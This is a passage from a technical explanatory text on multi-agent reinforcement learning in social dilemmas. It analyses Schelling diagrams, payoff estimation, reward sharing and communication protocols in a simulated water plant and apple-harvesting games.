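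The test misses the dilemma facing the boats with payoffs of 1, 5, 5 and 7, which can get stuck with one cooperator and a total catch of 17 tonnes when they could land 32. The formal definitions require the range in the third condition to begin at a lone cooperator or extend to full cooperation, but for these boats defecting gives a higher payoff only at intermediate numbers of cooperators. Listing the equilibria is therefore safer than relying on the test's yes-or-no result, and it takes no extra data.

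### Two ways of counting cooperators

Pretorius and colleagues mainly plot payoffs against the total number of cooperators, so a reader has to compare $R_c(n)$ with $R_d(n-1)$, which are diagonal from each other, to see what an agent would gain by defecting. Hughes and colleagues plot payoffs against the number of *other* cooperators, which puts an agent's two options one directly above the other. A reviewer of Pretorius and colleagues' paper recommended that layout for this reason.

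Mixing up the two counts can make a harmless game look like a dilemma. In the last row of the table above, for example, a boat never gains by defecting. In a group with two cooperators, each cooperator lands 4 tonnes and each defector 5. Defectors land more than cooperators in every mixed group, so someone reading a diagram of totals vertically would conclude that defecting increases a boat's catch. But a defector that switched would become the third cooperator and land 6 tonnes, which is more than it landed before, though still less than the remaining defector would land.

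Both Hughes and colleagues and Pretorius and colleagues write the second condition as $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$, which mixes two ways of counting cooperators. In $R_c(N)$, the number in brackets must be the total number of cooperators, because a cooperator in a group of *N* has at most *N* − 1 others. In $R_c(0)$, it must be the number of other cooperators, which makes the term the payoff of a lone cooperator, since nobody can measure a cooperator's payoff in a group that has none. Anyone who programs the test has to rewrite the formula first, as the list of conditions above does.

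### How much restraint counts as cooperating

Restraint is a matter of degree, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that any line between cooperating and defecting policies is a threshold that the researcher sets. A simplified version of the water plant shows how much can depend on it. Suppose that each controller keeps its valve closed for a fixed share of the time, whatever the water level. Defectors never close their valves. Cooperators close theirs 40 percent of the time in one version and 50 percent in another, and would count as cooperators under the 35 percent rule in both. With an inflow of 0.055, a starting stock of 0.5 and a test of 100 steps, one controller receives the following amounts of water:

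| Other controllers that cooperate | Cooperating, at 40% | Defecting, at 40% | Cooperating, at 50% | Defecting, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.67 |

At 40 percent, four cooperators use up the starting stock just as the test ends. If one defects, the plant runs dry after 33 steps and the defector loses along with everyone else, so full cooperation is stable. At 50 percent, the cooperators leave enough water for a single defector to draw for 67 steps before the plant runs dry, and the defector gains. Both versions meet the three conditions, but only at 50 percent would a designer have to stop agents from leaving a fully cooperating group. Controllers that barely qualify as cooperators, at 35 percent, would run the plant dry after 50 steps even without a defector.

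The restraint a group needs also depends on the length of the test. At an inflow of 0.055, a group needs about 44.5 percent restraint to last a standard episode of 1,000 steps. It needs only 40 percent to last 100 steps, because the starting stock covers a larger share of the demand. A 100-step test would therefore make a group at 40 percent look sustainable, even though it would fail a tenth of the way through a standard episode.

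The training and testing conditions also differ. A controller trained at an inflow of 0.03 learned its restraint under severe scarcity, which its partners also faced. At 0.055 it may close its valve more than it needs to, or respond badly to partners who rarely close theirs. The payoffs then describe a choice between two habits learned under other conditions, a choice that agents trained at 0.055 might never face. Willis and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training both kinds of policy in the same game and changing only the rewards.

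The incentives can change during training even if the game stays the same, so a diagram drawn early in training can be out of date by the end. In the apple game, Perolat and colleagues compared agents that fire the time-out beam with agents that do not. After 500 episodes of training, every agent's harvest fell when one of the others switched from firing to not firing. After 3,000 episodes, if more than five agents were already not firing, another such switch raised the harvest of those still firing. At that stage, an agent harvested the most by firing, whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for all to fire, although the group's average harvest was highest with seven agents not firing.

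### Policies missing from the diagram

A Nash equilibrium of an empirical game is stable only against the policies the researcher included. In the 50 percent version of the water plant, three cooperators and one defector form an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the plant runs dry after 67 steps, having delivered about 4.2 of the 6 units it could have supplied over the full test.

The defector would do better, however, if it kept its valve open 90 percent of the time instead of always, because the water would then last all 100 steps. It would receive 2.25 units instead of 1.67, and each cooperator would receive 1.25 instead of 0.83. The group would use all 6 units but share them unequally. The waste in the diagram arises only because the defector cannot choose a moderate policy there.

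The test can also miss a dilemma that exists, and this mistake is more dangerous for a designer. Suppose that cooperators close their valves 45 percent of the time, which matches the inflow exactly. An agent that switches to always keeping its valve open receives 1.11 units instead of 1.38, so full cooperation appears stable. But an agent that opens its valve 75 percent of the time receives 1.88 units, so there is an incentive to defect. The diagram misses this incentive because its greedy policy keeps the valve open all the time.

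A researcher can look for such policies by freezing all the agents except one and training that one to earn as much as it can against them. If it finds a better policy, the researcher adds the policy to the empirical game, recalculates the equilibrium and repeats the search. A method called policy-space response oracles works roughly this way. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) analyses a game that this method generated from a simplified form of poker. The search can prove that a supposed equilibrium is unstable, but failing to find a better policy doesn't prove that the equilibrium is stable, because the training may have missed one.

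### Errors in the measured payoffs

Even for the chosen policies, the payoffs are averages over a limited number of episodes, so they contain sampling error. Tuyls and colleagues showed that if every estimated payoff is within ε of its true average, then at a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, no agent can gain more than 2ε in true average payoff by switching to another of the game's policies. The bound is 2ε because the estimated payoff may be ε too high for staying and ε too low for switching.

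They also give a bound on how many episodes this takes. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, an average over *m* independent episodes lies within ε of the truth with a probability of at least

$$1 - 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}.$$

To calculate the confidence for the whole diagram, a researcher multiplies these probabilities for all its averages. For three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, with 63 to 133 games per pair, Tuyls and colleagues could guarantee an ε of 0.15 with a probability of only 0.78. A version they identified as the equilibrium choice could therefore still be worse than an alternative by up to 0.3 on a scale from certain loss to certain victory.

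The four-boat example needs more precision than that. It has eight averages, and a skipper gains one tonne by defecting, or 0.1 on a scale where 10 tonnes counts as 1. Getting the sign of every comparison right therefore requires an ε of 0.05, and the bound gives about 1,150 episodes per average for 95 percent confidence. The bound is calculated for the worst case of how much payoffs vary, so fewer episodes often suffice; Willis and colleagues used 225.

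More episodes do not help if they all use the same few trained agents. Willis and colleagues took each kind of policy from a single training run, so their averages give little evidence of how payoffs vary between training runs. Pretorius and colleagues tried to improve their estimates by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the recorded results. But they note that some payoffs had an effective sample size of one, and resampling a single value only returns that value. One of these payoffs was for a lone cooperator among fully independent controllers, which the second condition and the test for fear both depend on.

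Noise also biases the third condition towards finding a dilemma, because either fear or greed is enough to satisfy it. Suppose that defecting and cooperating actually earn the same reward, and that the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way. Then defecting will appear to earn more at one or both ends of the diagram in three cases out of four. Pretorius and colleagues report the largest difference in the range, which adds to the bias. A researcher should put a margin of error around a small positive difference before calling it a dilemma.

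Small errors in the payoffs can also greatly change the predicted outcome. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) points out that even when every estimated payoff is nearly right, the worst equilibrium of the estimated game can be arbitrarily better or worse than that of the true game. For the boats that never gain by defecting, full cooperation, at 8 tonnes each, is still the only equilibrium if the payoff when all four defect rises from 1 to 1.9 tonnes each. If it rises to 2.1, universal defection becomes an equilibrium too, because a lone cooperator lands only 2. An error of 0.2 tonnes can therefore change the worst predicted outcome from 8 tonnes per boat to 2.1.

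The guarantee from Tuyls and colleagues covers only the difference between estimated and true payoffs for the same set of policies. Pretorius and colleagues cite it as a link to the underlying Markov game, but running more episodes cannot account for policies outside that set.

### How much sharing removes the dilemma

A yes or no gives no indication of how strong the temptation is. Willis and colleagues measure its strength by asking how much of its own reward each agent can keep before selfish behaviour pays. If an agent keeps a fraction *s* and the rest goes in equal parts to the other *N* − 1 agents, its reward becomes

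$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

The self-interest level, *s\**, is the largest *s* at which every agent prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. It ranges from 1/*N*, where all agents have the same reward, to 1, where agents prefer to cooperate without sharing rewards. When the level is low, agents are strongly tempted to defect.

In simple cases it takes one line of algebra. Without sharing, an extra unit pays the taker when its gain *g* exceeds *c/N*, its share of the group's loss. With sharing, the taker keeps only *sg* of the gain. Its share of the damage is still *c/N*, because every agent suffers equally and the weights in the formula add up to 1. Taking the unit stops paying when *sg* falls below *c/N*, so

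$$s^* = \frac{c}{Ng}$$

as long as that is no more than 1. In the first four-boat fishery, *g* is 3 and *c* is 8, so skippers can keep up to two thirds of their catch. In a fleet of ten where an extra tonne costs the fleet two tonnes, they can keep only 20 percent.

The neighbour reward weight in the water study measures the same thing on another scale. If every agent is linked to every other, a weight of α corresponds to each agent keeping a fraction 1/(1 + α(*N* − 1)) of its reward. For the four boats, keeping two thirds corresponds to a weight of one sixth.

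For games too complex to solve with algebra, Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training agents. They start with agents that have learned to act selfishly, increase the sharing in stages, and look for the point at which the group's total reward recovers. This is a demanding test because the agents have to escape a bad equilibrium. The agents train for another 9,000 episodes at each stage, and the researchers repeat the whole procedure with five random seeds. Their estimate is the largest *s* whose average total reward is not significantly worse than the best one.

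In Commons Harvest, the harsher apple game, the seven agents together collected 295 apples on average when each kept 33 percent of its reward, and 540 when each kept 29 percent. Willis and colleagues therefore put the level between 29 and 33 percent. At 29 percent, an agent gets two and a half times as much reward from an apple it picks as from one that another agent picks.

The researchers put the level of Clean Up slightly lower, at between 0.25 and 0.29. In this game, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. The evidence for ranking it lower is weak, because at 29 percent the total was worse than the best with a *p*-value of 0.06, which is significant only because the researchers set their cut-off at 0.1. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same level.

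The level falls as *N* grows, so the formula predicts a change like the one in Commons Harvest, where groups of two to four coped without sharing and groups of five to seven collapsed. If the temptation first appeared at five agents, the ratio *c/g* would be between 4 and 5, and the level for seven agents would be between 0.57 and 0.71, about twice the measured level.

One likely reason is that escaping a collapse takes more sharing than avoiding one. The small groups started from agents that already harvested well, whereas the estimate for seven agents was made from a group that had collapsed. When Willis and colleagues started seven agents from policies learned alone, the group learned to cooperate even if each agent kept slightly more than the estimated level allows, though it took longer. The formula also leaves out learning difficulties and treats the damage from an extra apple as fixed,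 although the last apple in a patch matters far more than the others. The small groups' good harvests don't show that their level was 1, because nobody tested whether a collapsed group of four could recover without sharing.

Willis and colleagues then drew Schelling diagrams to check whether the games were social dilemmas, using a stricter definition that requires the group's total reward to rise whenever an agent switches to cooperating. Commons Harvest passed because an agent always did better by defecting, while each additional cooperator raised the total. Clean Up also passed, and its total jumped between one cooperator and two because two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution. Externality Mushrooms failed because the total was highest when one agent defected. The apple game with the beam would also fail this test if not firing counted as cooperating, since the group did best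 with some agents still firing.

The self-interest level can also mislead. It is 4/7 in the second four-boat fishery, where universal cooperation is already stable, and 2/3 in the first, where universal cooperation is not stable. The level is lower in the second fishery because the definition requires cooperation to be in each boat's interest whatever the others do, and a third cooperator does less good there, since the one remaining defector gains nothing from it. A designer who looked only at the level would therefore prescribe more sharing for the second fishery, which needs none if all four boats start out cooperating.

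## Choosing what agents send to one another

Sharing reward changes a controller's objective, so a designer might prefer to change only what the controllers send to one another. Pretorius and colleagues compared seven ways of connecting the four valve controllers at their simulated water plant. In one, the controllers had no contact, while in others they exchanged messages whose meaning they had to learn. The researchers ran every design at three neighbour reward weights. At a weight of 0.1, they classed only NeurComm as free of a social dilemma, though their results make it doubtful that its messages were the reason.

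The test of mixed groups ran for 100 steps with an inflow of 0.055 units per step. At that rate, four open valves empty the plant after about 11 steps. For the water to last, the valves have to stay closed 40 percent of the time, although a policy counts as cooperating if it keeps its valve closed more than 35 percent of the time and as defecting if it does so less than 25 percent of the time.

In every design, each controller observes the plant's water level and how much water it has supplied so far. Communication therefore gives the controllers no new information about the water level. They can learn from it how much their neighbours have drawn, how likely their neighbours are to open their valves, or whatever else the messages come to convey through training.

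### What each of the seven designs shares

All seven designs use an algorithm called advantage actor-critic, or A2C. Each controller has an actor, which outputs the probability of opening the valve, and a critic, which predicts the discounted reward still to come. In its simplest form, the algorithm compares each step with the critic's prediction:

$$A = r + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{current state}),$$

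where *r* is the reward for the step, *V* is the critic's prediction and γ is the discount factor. If *A* is positive, the step went better than predicted, and the algorithm makes the controller's last action more likely. If *A* is negative, it makes that action less likely.

The neighbour reward weight α enters through the reward. Controller *i* learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\Big(r_{i,t}+\alpha\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i} r_{j,t}\Big)\right],$$

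where $r_{i,t}$ is the water it supplies at step *t* and $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of its neighbours. The idea comes from Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, who called α a spatial discount factor. In their version, rewards also count from agents further away, with a weight of α² at two links and α³ at three. They introduced it to make training more stable, which is a different purpose from removing a dilemma.

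The designs differ in what passes along the links:

| Design | What a controller receives from its neighbours | How the controllers' training is connected |
|---|---|---|
| IA2C | nothing | not connected |
| NA2C | their observations | the critic also takes in the neighbours' actions |
| FPrint | their observations and their probabilities of opening the valve | as in NA2C |
| ConseNet | their observations | as in NA2C, and neighbours average their value estimates |
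| DIAL | their observations and a learned message | each sender's message is trained on the receivers' errors |
| CommNet | their observations and the average of their learned messages | as in DIAL |
| NeurComm | their observations, probabilities and learned messages, kept separate | as in DIAL |

In the water study by Pretorius and colleagues, IA2C stands for independent A2C, and its controllers are the independent learners in the comparison. NA2C is a networked version of MADDPG, a method whose critics receive more information than its actors do. Chu and colleagues use "IA2C" for the design that Pretorius and colleagues call NA2C, and Chu and colleagues did not test fully disconnected agents.

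In NA2C, a neighbour's observation contains the water level, which the controller already knows, and the amount the neighbour has supplied, so the only new information is a record of past use. FPrint, short for policy fingerprints, adds each neighbour's current probability of opening its valve. This should help learning, because a controller can then tell whether its results changed because of its own actions or because of a change in a neighbour's policy.

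ConseNet takes its averaging step from *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018). Each agent sees only its own reward, uses it to update its value estimate, then moves that estimate towards its neighbours' estimates. If one controller's estimate for the current state is 8 units of water and its neighbour's is 2, both estimates move towards 5. After many rounds the estimates agree throughout the network, and each agent's actor learns from the common estimate. Zhang and colleagues designed the method to maximise the average return of the whole network, and proved that it converges when the value estimates are linear functions. An agent trained this way is no longer selfish, even if its neighbours' rewards are not added to its own.

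In DIAL, CommNet and NeurComm, agents send strings of numbers that have no fixed meaning. According to *ACCNet* (2017), which proposes a related method, each DIAL agent has its own network and outputs a message that the other agents receive as input one step later. A CommNet agent sends its hidden state, the numbers computed inside its network, and each receiver gets the average over the other agents. The average doesn't show who sent what. If one neighbour sends +1 and another sends −1, the receiver gets 0, the same as if both had sent 0. NeurComm keeps the neighbours' messages separate and includes the neighbours' action probabilities, which Chu and colleagues intended to reduce the loss of information.

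Training gives these messages a meaning through the chain rule. Let $L_j$ be the training error of the receiving controller *j*, $m_{ij}$ the message that controller *i* sends it, and $\theta_i$ the network weights that produce the message. The algorithm changes those weights using

$$\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial \theta_i}=\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial m_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\partial m_{ij}}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

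The first factor measures how the receiver's error would change if the message changed slightly, and the second measures how the message would change if the sender's weights did. A communication channel is called differentiable if this calculation can be carried through it. Chu and colleagues show formally that the part of an agent that produces messages learns from the other agents' errors.

A sender trained this way learns to send informative messages, which is different from learning to leave water for its neighbours. The calculation takes the receiver's reward as given and accounts only for how a better message would have helped the receiver predict or act. But if the sender uses the same hidden state to write messages and operate its valve, training its messages can also change how it operates the valve.

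ConseNet, DIAL, CommNet and NeurComm therefore let one controller's training directly change another's network. Below, we call these four designs coupled and IA2C, NA2C and FPrint uncoupled.

### Restraint at each inflow

Pretorius and colleagues trained every design at seven inflow rates and measured its average restraint. An episode can last its full 1,000 steps only if the group draws no more than $0.5+1000c$ units, where $c$ is the inflow. Four valves that never closed would draw 100 units, so the valves must stay closed for at least a fraction $1-(0.5+1000c)/100$ of the time. The table compares this minimum with the averages the designs reached. Restraint is given in percent, and each range runs from the lowest design in the group to the highest.

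| Inflow | Minimum needed | α = 0, uncoupled | α = 0, coupled | α = 0.1, uncoupled | α = 0.1, coupled | α = 1, uncoupled | α = 1, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 | 16–20 | 16–18 | 2–5 | 5–21 |
| 0.088 | 11.5 | 10–20 | 5–6 | 15–20 | 17–20 | 12–14 | 6–17 |
| 0.077 | 22.5 | 21–25 | 14–16 | 24–29 | 17–19 | 23–29 | 19–28 |
| 0.065 | 34.5 | 22–25 | 22–30 | 37–39 | 18–19 | 33–39 | 28–36 |
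| 0.053 | 46.5 | 13–29 | 32–38 | 46–47 | 28–30 | 46–53 | 37–45 |
| 0.042 | 57.5 | 2 | 42–47 | 52–54 | 36–40 | 56–59 | 49–52 |
| 0.030 | 69.5 | 2 | 49–51 | 33–34 | 48–49 | 66–69 | 49–59 |

IA2C shows the effect of sharing reward most clearly, because its controllers receive no information from one another at any weight α. At an inflow of 0.042, their restraint was 2 percent with α at 0, 54 percent at 0.1 and 59 percent at 1. Pretorius and colleagues describe these controllers as disconnected, so strictly they have no neighbours whose reward could count. The weight presumably applied to them anyway, since chance would be unlikely to explain changes this large and regular.

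The water controllers needed remarkably little shared reward. At a weight of 0.1, a controller still counts its own water ten times as heavily as a neighbour's. The seven apple harvesters that Willis and colleagues trained recovered only when each kept about 29 percent of its reward, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.4. However, the harvesters had to escape from a collapse, while the water controllers started from scratch.

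Sharing observations and policies, by contrast, made almost no difference. At a weight of 0.1, the restraint of NA2C and FPrint stayed within five percentage points of IA2C's at every inflow. With selfish rewards, restraint fell to 2 percent in all three designs at the two lowest inflows. FPrint controllers could see how much each neighbour had drawn and how likely it was to draw again, yet they drained the plant as fast as controllers that saw nothing of one another. This suggests that information about neighbours is not enough to change the incentives.

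Coupling the training greatly raised or lowered restraint, depending on the reward weight. With selfish rewards and an inflow of 0.03, restraint was about 50 percent in the coupled designs and 2 percent in the others. With a reward weight of 0.1 and an inflow of 0.065, it was 18 to 19 percent in the coupled designs and 37 to 39 percent in the others.

Pretorius and colleagues suggest that controllers that communicate may need less restraint because they coordinate better and can draw closer to the plant's limit without emptying it. This can't be the full explanation, because the minimum restraint in the table depends only on the amount of water, and no timing of the valves can lower it. Restraint averaged 19 percent, but an episode needs 34.5 percent, so at least some episodes ended early with an empty plant. We can't tell how many without the spread behind the averages. At a steady 19 percent,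 the plant would run dry after 31 steps.

Only the uncoupled designs with fully shared reward stayed within seven percentage points of the minimum at every inflow. Other groups came as close or closer at some inflows but missed it by much more at others. Agents that shared reward without sending messages managed the plant best over the whole range.

### The collapse at the lowest inflow

At a weight of 0.1, the restraint of IA2C, NA2C and FPrint rose steadily as water grew scarcer, reached 52 to 54 percent at an inflow of 0.042, then fell to 33 or 34 percent at 0.03. Pretorius and colleagues conclude that extreme scarcity makes restraint hard to learn and that this leads to a tragedy of the commons. A reviewer had proposed that conditions were so bad that cooperation no longer benefited the agents.

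The group still benefited greatly from cooperation. At this inflow, four controllers that never close their valves run the plant dry after 7 steps and supply 0.18 units each, while four that hold back enough to last the whole episode supply 7.6 units each. But a controller gains nothing by holding back unless others do too. If one closes its valve 70 percent of the time while the other three keep theirs open, the plant lasts only about 9.5 steps, and that controller receives 0.07 units instead of 0.18.

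The controllers may also never have experienced a lasting supply early in training. An untrained controller has no preference between the two actions, so it opens its valve about half the time. Four of them together draw 0.05 units per step, so the supply never runs out while they explore if the inflow is 0.053 or more. At 0.042 it lasts about 62 steps, and at 0.03 only 25. With selfish rewards, restraint in the uncoupled designs vanished at exactly those two inflows. This is consistent with a failure of learning, but restraint recovered at 0.042 with a weight of only 0.1, so the reward mattered as well.

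In the coupled designs, some of the policies that count as cooperating may have learned very little. At an inflow of 0.03, the controllers' restraint was 49 to 51 percent with selfish rewards and 48 to 49 percent at a weight of 0.1, about what random choice would produce. With selfish rewards, restraint rose smoothly from 0 towards 50 percent as the inflow fell and episodes presumably became shorter. This would be expected if the controllers had less experience to learn from and so stayed closer to their untrained behaviour. The published averages cannot settle the question, but a researcher could measure the networks' restraint before training, or test whether trained controllers close their valves more often when the water is low.

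Restraint also appeared at an inflow of 0.1, where closing a valve only leaves water unused. Selfish controllers learned to keep their valves open all the time, but at a weight of 0.1, all seven designs kept them closed 16 to 20 percent of the time. Some of the restraint measured at that weight must therefore come from something other than the incentive to save water, perhaps incomplete training. The cutoff for a defecting policy is only a few points above that range.

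### The equilibria at a weight of 0.1

When Pretorius and colleagues tested the mixed groups, they found that in most designs a controller did better by cooperating unless all the others cooperated, in which case it did better by defecting. Such a group settles at three cooperators and one defector.

The comparison that decides whether full cooperation is stable is the one a controller faces when the other three cooperate. These are the approximate ranges of the average payoffs when the researchers resampled their results:

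| Design | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| IA2C | 1.0–1.6 | 0.7–1.0 |
| NA2C | 1.0–1.8 | 2.0 |
| FPrint | 0.9–1.9 | 1.6–2.0 |
| ConseNet | 1.0–1.6 | 1.9 |
| DIAL | 1.0–1.6 | 1.7 |
| CommNet | 1.2–1.5 | 1.9 |
| NeurComm | 1.3–1.8 | 0.8 |

Full cooperation is an equilibrium in both NeurComm and IA2C, even though IA2C's controllers send one another nothing. It is NeurComm's only equilibrium, but an IA2C group can also settle at two cooperators and two defectors, where no controller gains by switching. Pretorius and colleagues call both of IA2C's equilibria unstable because a group with three cooperators and one defector could move to either equilibrium. The defector would gain by cooperating, and each cooperator would gain by defecting.

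With IA2C, a defector earned about 1.4 in a group with two cooperators but only about 0.85 with three. This is odd because another cooperator would have left more water for the defector if every group had used the same policies. The researchers probably drew different policies for the two groups, so the second equilibrium may depend on which ones they drew.

DIAL and CommNet reached equilibria where the group earned the most. Pretorius and colleagues still call these equilibria inefficient, arguing that all sectors of society matter equally and the defector receives more water than the cooperators. Their objection is about fairness, since no group of these policies achieved a higher total. A designer would therefore need better policies to get more water from DIAL, and would have to stop one controller from taking more to make the shares equal.

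### Why NeurComm passed

When all four NeurComm controllers cooperated, each supplied an estimated average of about 1.54 units. This is slightly too high, since the plant can supply only 6 units in 100 steps, or 1.5 per controller, but it shows that the group used practically all the water. With no water to spare, one defector empties the plant early and loses its own supply too.

In the fixed-share version of the plant, too, full cooperation was stable only when the cooperators left little water unused. If a defector keeps its valve closed 18 percent of the time, about the average NeurComm learned at high inflows, defecting becomes more rewarding than cooperating once the cooperators' restraint passes a threshold between 44 and 45 percent.

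| Cooperators' restraint | Each controller's supply if all cooperate | A lone defector's supply |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 1.50 | 0.98 |
| 48% | 1.30 | 2.05 |

NeurComm's cooperating policies came mainly from the two lowest inflows, where its average restraint was 37 and 48 percent. DIAL's averages there were 36 and 48 percent. The two designs had nearly identical restraint but got opposite results in the test, and their policies covered a range in which the result reverses. If the groups that tested a NeurComm defector happened to contain more of the 37 percent policies, and the DIAL groups more of the 48 percent ones, the difference would appear even if the messages had no effect. The fixed-share plant can't prove that this happened, because real controllers can respond to the water level. It does show that researchers need to match the cooperators' restraint before attributing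 the difference to the protocol.

The payoff of about 0.8 for a lone defector in NeurComm also hardly varied when the researchers resampled it. This could mean that the measurement is precise, or that it comes from only one or two distinct results, as some payoffs in this study did.

They also report that NeurComm controllers do best by cooperating, however many others cooperate. The evidence for this is weak when fewer others cooperate. With two others cooperating, the resampled averages ranged from about 0.6 to 1.2 for cooperating and from 0.7 to 0.9 for defecting, so defecting could easily be the better choice.

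When all agents cooperated, NeurComm had a higher total supply and scored better on sustainability than DIAL and CommNet, but it shared the water less equally. Pretorius and colleagues take this as some evidence that NeurComm coordinates better. The higher total could also result from cooperators leaving less water unused.

### Equilibria at the other two weights

NeurComm lost its advantage when the reward weight changed. With selfish rewards it had inefficient equilibria, and only DIAL and CommNet had an equilibrium in which all four agents cooperated and both the individual and the group did as well as possible. If NeurComm's messages alone removed the dilemma, they should have done so here, even without a shared reward.

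With selfish rewards, too few of the policies from IA2C, NA2C and FPrint were restrained enough to form a group of four cooperators. The diagram for those designs therefore has no point for full cooperation, so the test cannot be completed. At every weight, ConseNet's equilibria resembled those of the designs with messages. Pretorius and colleagues attribute this to ConseNet's averaging step, which is further evidence that connected training matters more than the messages do.

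When reward is fully shared, the controllers are all trained to maximise the same objective, so one controller's own water payoff no longer measures what it is trained to maximise. Pretorius and colleagues therefore looked for the combination of cooperators and defectors with the highest average payoff. This was full cooperation in ConseNet, DIAL, CommNet and NeurComm, but a mix of cooperators and defectors in IA2C, NA2C and FPrint.

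That last result can occur even when the simpler designs have learned their original task well, because the test gave them a different one. Their policies had been trained to last 1,000 steps at inflows as low as 0.03, so they learned to keep their valves closed as much as 69 percent of the time. At an inflow of 0.055, four controllers with that much restraint would use barely half of the water available in 100 steps. Adding a defector puts the rest to use, so the mix can do best.

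### What the reviewers asked, and what changed

NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Pretorius and colleagues raised several of these doubts. They asked why NeurComm did better than the rest, and one wanted to see the same analysis in the apple game. The study had only one environment and four agents, and according to the meta-review, the reviewers disagreed about whether this was too small to be meaningful. The final paper still covers one plant with four valves.

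The researchers added the measures of total supply, equality and sustainability to answer the question about NeurComm. The reviewer who had asked for a closer look found these additions promising but "more 'descriptive' than 'causal'", and recommended testing specific hypotheses about how a type of communication changes the incentives. In the final paper, the researchers call their work descriptive and leave such tests for later.

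Another reviewer argued that some of the good equilibria might result from having only four players, because in a small group one controller's switch changes the whole system. If the diagram's curves kept their shape as the number of players grew, the equilibrium would move towards fewer cooperators, but the point with the highest average payoff would not move. The reviewer acknowledged that real curves would probably change shape, and thought that NeurComm's result would hold despite this argument.

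The simplified plant gives a less favorable result for NeurComm, because full cooperation that is stable among four controllers need not be stable among forty, even if the controllers, their messages and the total demand for water stay the same. The simulation gives each valve a flow of 0.1/*N*, so a larger group draws the same total through smaller valves. Cooperators are again at 40 percent restraint and a defector is at 18 percent. With four controllers, defecting reduces a controller's supply by a third, because its extra draw alone empties the plant after 48 steps. With twelve, cooperating and defecting bring the same amount. With forty, the plant lasts 90 steps even with a defector, which receives 0.185 units instead of the 0.150 it would get by cooperating.

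The reviewer also found that the definition of a new concept, the "networked system inefficiency", did not match its formal conditions. The submitted version described it as a system in which *all* the equilibria are inefficient, but systems with only *some* inefficient equilibria could also meet the conditions. A designer has to change the system if all the equilibria are bad, but may only need to start the controllers in a cooperative state if some are good. IA2C has an efficient equilibrium and an inefficient one, so it would not have counted under the original wording. The final paper requires at least one inefficient equilibrium and replaces the new term with "sequential social dilemma".

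The correction is incomplete because the formal conditions still miss systems in which defecting pays only when an intermediate number of agents cooperate. In IA2C, defecting clearly pays only when exactly two others cooperate. A lone cooperator appears to earn slightly more than it would by defecting, though that comparison relies on a payoff estimated from an effective sample size of one. If that estimate is right, IA2C does not meet the formal conditions for a dilemma either, so NeurComm is not the only exception. But IA2C still has a bad equilibrium in which a real system could get stuck.

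### Separating the message from the training

The reviewers also noted that DIAL was not compared with RIAL, or reinforced inter-agent learning. RIAL agents choose messages in the same way as other actions and learn from their own rewards which ones to send. No error passes back from the receiver to the sender. Agents learn to communicate under both algorithms, but only DIAL connects their training, so the comparison would have helped isolate the effect of that connection.

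Without such a control, the seven designs don't isolate the effect of information. Moving from IA2C to NA2C adds observations and a better-informed critic. Moving from NA2C to NeurComm adds action probabilities, messages, extra network layers and training on other controllers' errors, all at once. A designer who has a system with learned messages can separate some of these with three further runs:

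- Train with the messages in place but block the errors from passing back through them. If restraint changes, the connected training contributed to it.
- Train normally, then replace the messages during the test with messages recorded from other episodes. If the controllers behave the same, they were not using the content.
- Give disconnected controllers the same extra network layers, with inputs that carry no information. If restraint changes, the size of the network contributed.

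All three runs need the same reward weight and several training seeds. The cooperators' restraint also has to match across runs, such as by selecting policies between 40 and 42 percent from every design. Otherwise the third run could change the result just because its group is more cautious.

Outside the water plant, Chu and colleagues tested the protocols on traffic lights and on a line of cars that adjust their speeds to one another. NeurComm learned faster and controlled traffic better than the other communication protocols. A suitable reward weight also improved learning in the designs without messages, which is consistent with the strong effect of a weight of 0.1 on IA2C. They report in the notes to their code, *deeprl dist*, that they repeated the traffic-light experiments on a newer version of the simulator and reached the same conclusions. These results support NeurComm as a way of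 coordinating, but they don't test it on a shared stock that agents can use up. A traffic light can harm its neighbour by letting a queue build up on the neighbour's road, but it can't deplete a resource that both need.

Much of the later work on networked learners also concentrates on coordination. The tasks in the benchmark suite COGNAC, for example, are all cooperative and are modelled on power grids, traffic and computer networks. They test whether agents can pursue a common goal, so a high score is little evidence of how a design handles conflicting goals.

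In a case closer to the water plant, Verma and Dhar's *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic and Sequential Watershed Management* (2023) treats a river basin as a common-pool resource with several self-interested users. Water reaches the upstream users first, so their positions are not symmetrical, unlike those of four valves on one tank. A Schelling diagram that only counts cooperators would omit their location along the river, which is important. *Learning Multi-Agent Reservoir Cooperative Operations Over Multi-Relational Directed Acyclic Graph* (2026) also builds the direction of flow into its network of reservoirs, but its method has not yet been tried on a real reservoir system.

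The water study gives better support for putting a small weight on neighbours' rewards than for any message protocol. At moderate scarcity, a weight of just 0.1 brought disconnected controllers to within a few points of the restraint they needed. This required a meter on each neighbour's pipe but no channel for learned messages. At the lowest inflow the small weight was not enough, and only fully shared reward brought restraint close to what the plant required. Pretorius and colleagues planned to study larger systems, more environments and why particular equilibria arise.

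## Choosing what agents see of the resource

Every controller at the simulated water plant saw the exact water level, so Pretorius and colleagues could not test the effect of a blurred or missing reading. It is a theorem that a single, perfectly rational agent manages a resource better when it sees more of it. The theorem does not cover groups of learning agents, because they are not perfectly rational and one agent's knowledge changes what the others should do.

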